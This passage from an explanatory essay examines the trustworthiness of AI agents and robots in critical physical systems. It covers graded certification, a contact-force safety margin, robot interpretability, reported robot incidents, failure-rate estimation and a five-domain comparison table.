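The evidence is thinnest for AI agents and robots that act on physical systems. Al-Refai and colleagues argue that trustworthiness is a single problem, which researchers in the four fields they survey approach in different ways. They find the same gaps in all four, from power grids to communication networks. Agents lack safety guarantees for unfamiliar or hostile conditions, researchers have no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness, few systems combine formal verification with monitoring during operation, and human oversight is inadequate.

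The proposed shared framework uses graded certification, as in aviation, where a part whose failure could bring down an aircraft needs much stronger evidence than a reading light. This is a sensible way to match evidence to the harm an error could cause, but a grade only determines how much evidence an agent needs, so engineers in each field still have to decide what the agent must get right.

Suppose an agent has to disconnect some customers to prevent a blackout. A conventional simulator can check that the agent's plan keeps every voltage within limits, but a plan that cuts off a hospital might pass as easily as one that cuts off a car park. The right plan also depends on what the operators intend, which the voltage limits don't capture. Engineers could add a rule about hospitals, but they would also have to think of water pumps and patients on ventilators at home.

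Robots make the definition of failure depend on the person they touch. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose a safety margin for contact:

margin = 1 − (contact force / greatest allowable force)

A push of 80 newtons has a margin of 0.2 if the limit is 100 newtons. If the same push lands on a more delicate part of the body, where the limit is 50 newtons, the margin is −0.6, which is a violation. The formula works in both cases, but the robot can apply it only if it recognises what it is touching.

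Pagliarani and colleagues also want people to be able to interpret the robot. If an assistive arm is carrying a cup, the person beside it needs to know early whether the arm will hand over the cup or put it down. An exaggerated movement can make the goal obvious sooner, but it may also be further from what the person expected. The paper presents its measures of these qualities as candidates that researchers still have to validate with different users and tasks.

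Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, mention a Unitree humanoid robot that lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment. They also cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture a skull. Incidents give some idea of what can go wrong, but they can't provide a failure rate alone, because nobody knows how many hours the robots have worked. Al-Refai and colleagues add that benchmark tests often don't match what operators need.

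Until operators have better data, they can require a person to approve an agent's switching plan, or limit a robot's speed and weight so that it can't injure anyone. These limits also let operators collect the missing hours of experience at an acceptable risk.

### What transfers from one domain to another

Engineers have to estimate failure rates the same way in every domain. They divide failures by opportunities to fail, whether they count forecasts, miles, patients or robot hours, and 30,000 independent trials without a failure support the same conclusion in each case. Engineers planning for recovery also need to ask the same questions in every domain: how they will notice a failure, what the system will fall back on, and who will restore it.

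Yang and colleagues would disagree with part of this. They compare 24 elements of AI governance and conclude that only two, dataset security and software auditing, carry over unchanged to physical systems. Another 17, including reliability and recovery, need reformulating, and five are new. They are right that physical systems need different answers, but engineers still reach those answers by asking the same questions. A chatbot can stop at any moment, while a car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing, and a robot that cuts its power may drop the patient it is lifting.

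Each domain needs its own definitions of failure, because these definitions contain most of what people know about the work. A forecast can fail by being inconsistent, a proof by proving the wrong theorem, and a sepsis alert by arriving after the doctor has noticed the sepsis. Reviewers' tasks must also differ by domain for the same reason. A hurricane specialist compares models with live observations, while a mathematician reads the definitions and lets software check the proof. Telling both to "review the AI's output" would waste most of the mathematician's time on the proof and give the specialist almost no guidance.

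The table compares the five domains. Its last column gives the evidence that people need in addition to a good record.

| Domain | Agreed right answer | Bounded envelope | Feedback | Cost of an unnoticed error | Someone able to check | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasts | Yes | Mostly, except for unprecedented storms | Days | High | Yes, with other models and live data | Little for tracks, more for extreme winds |
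| Formal proof | Yes, once people agree on the statement | Yes | Hours to days | Usually low | Yes, software for the steps and experts for the statement | An expert reading of the statement |
| Driving | Yes for crashes, less so for good driving | Partly, by city and weather | Immediate for crashes, slow for harmless misreadings | Very high | Rarely in time | Tests of how the car reads rare scenes |
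| Medicine | Often | Partly, since hospitals and patients differ | Weeks to years | High | Often, if they have independent findings | Local trials and evidence of what the system responds to |
| Agents and robots in critical systems | Only in part | Rarely | Varies | Very high | Sometimes, if the action can wait | Field data and tests of intention, with strict limits meanwhile |
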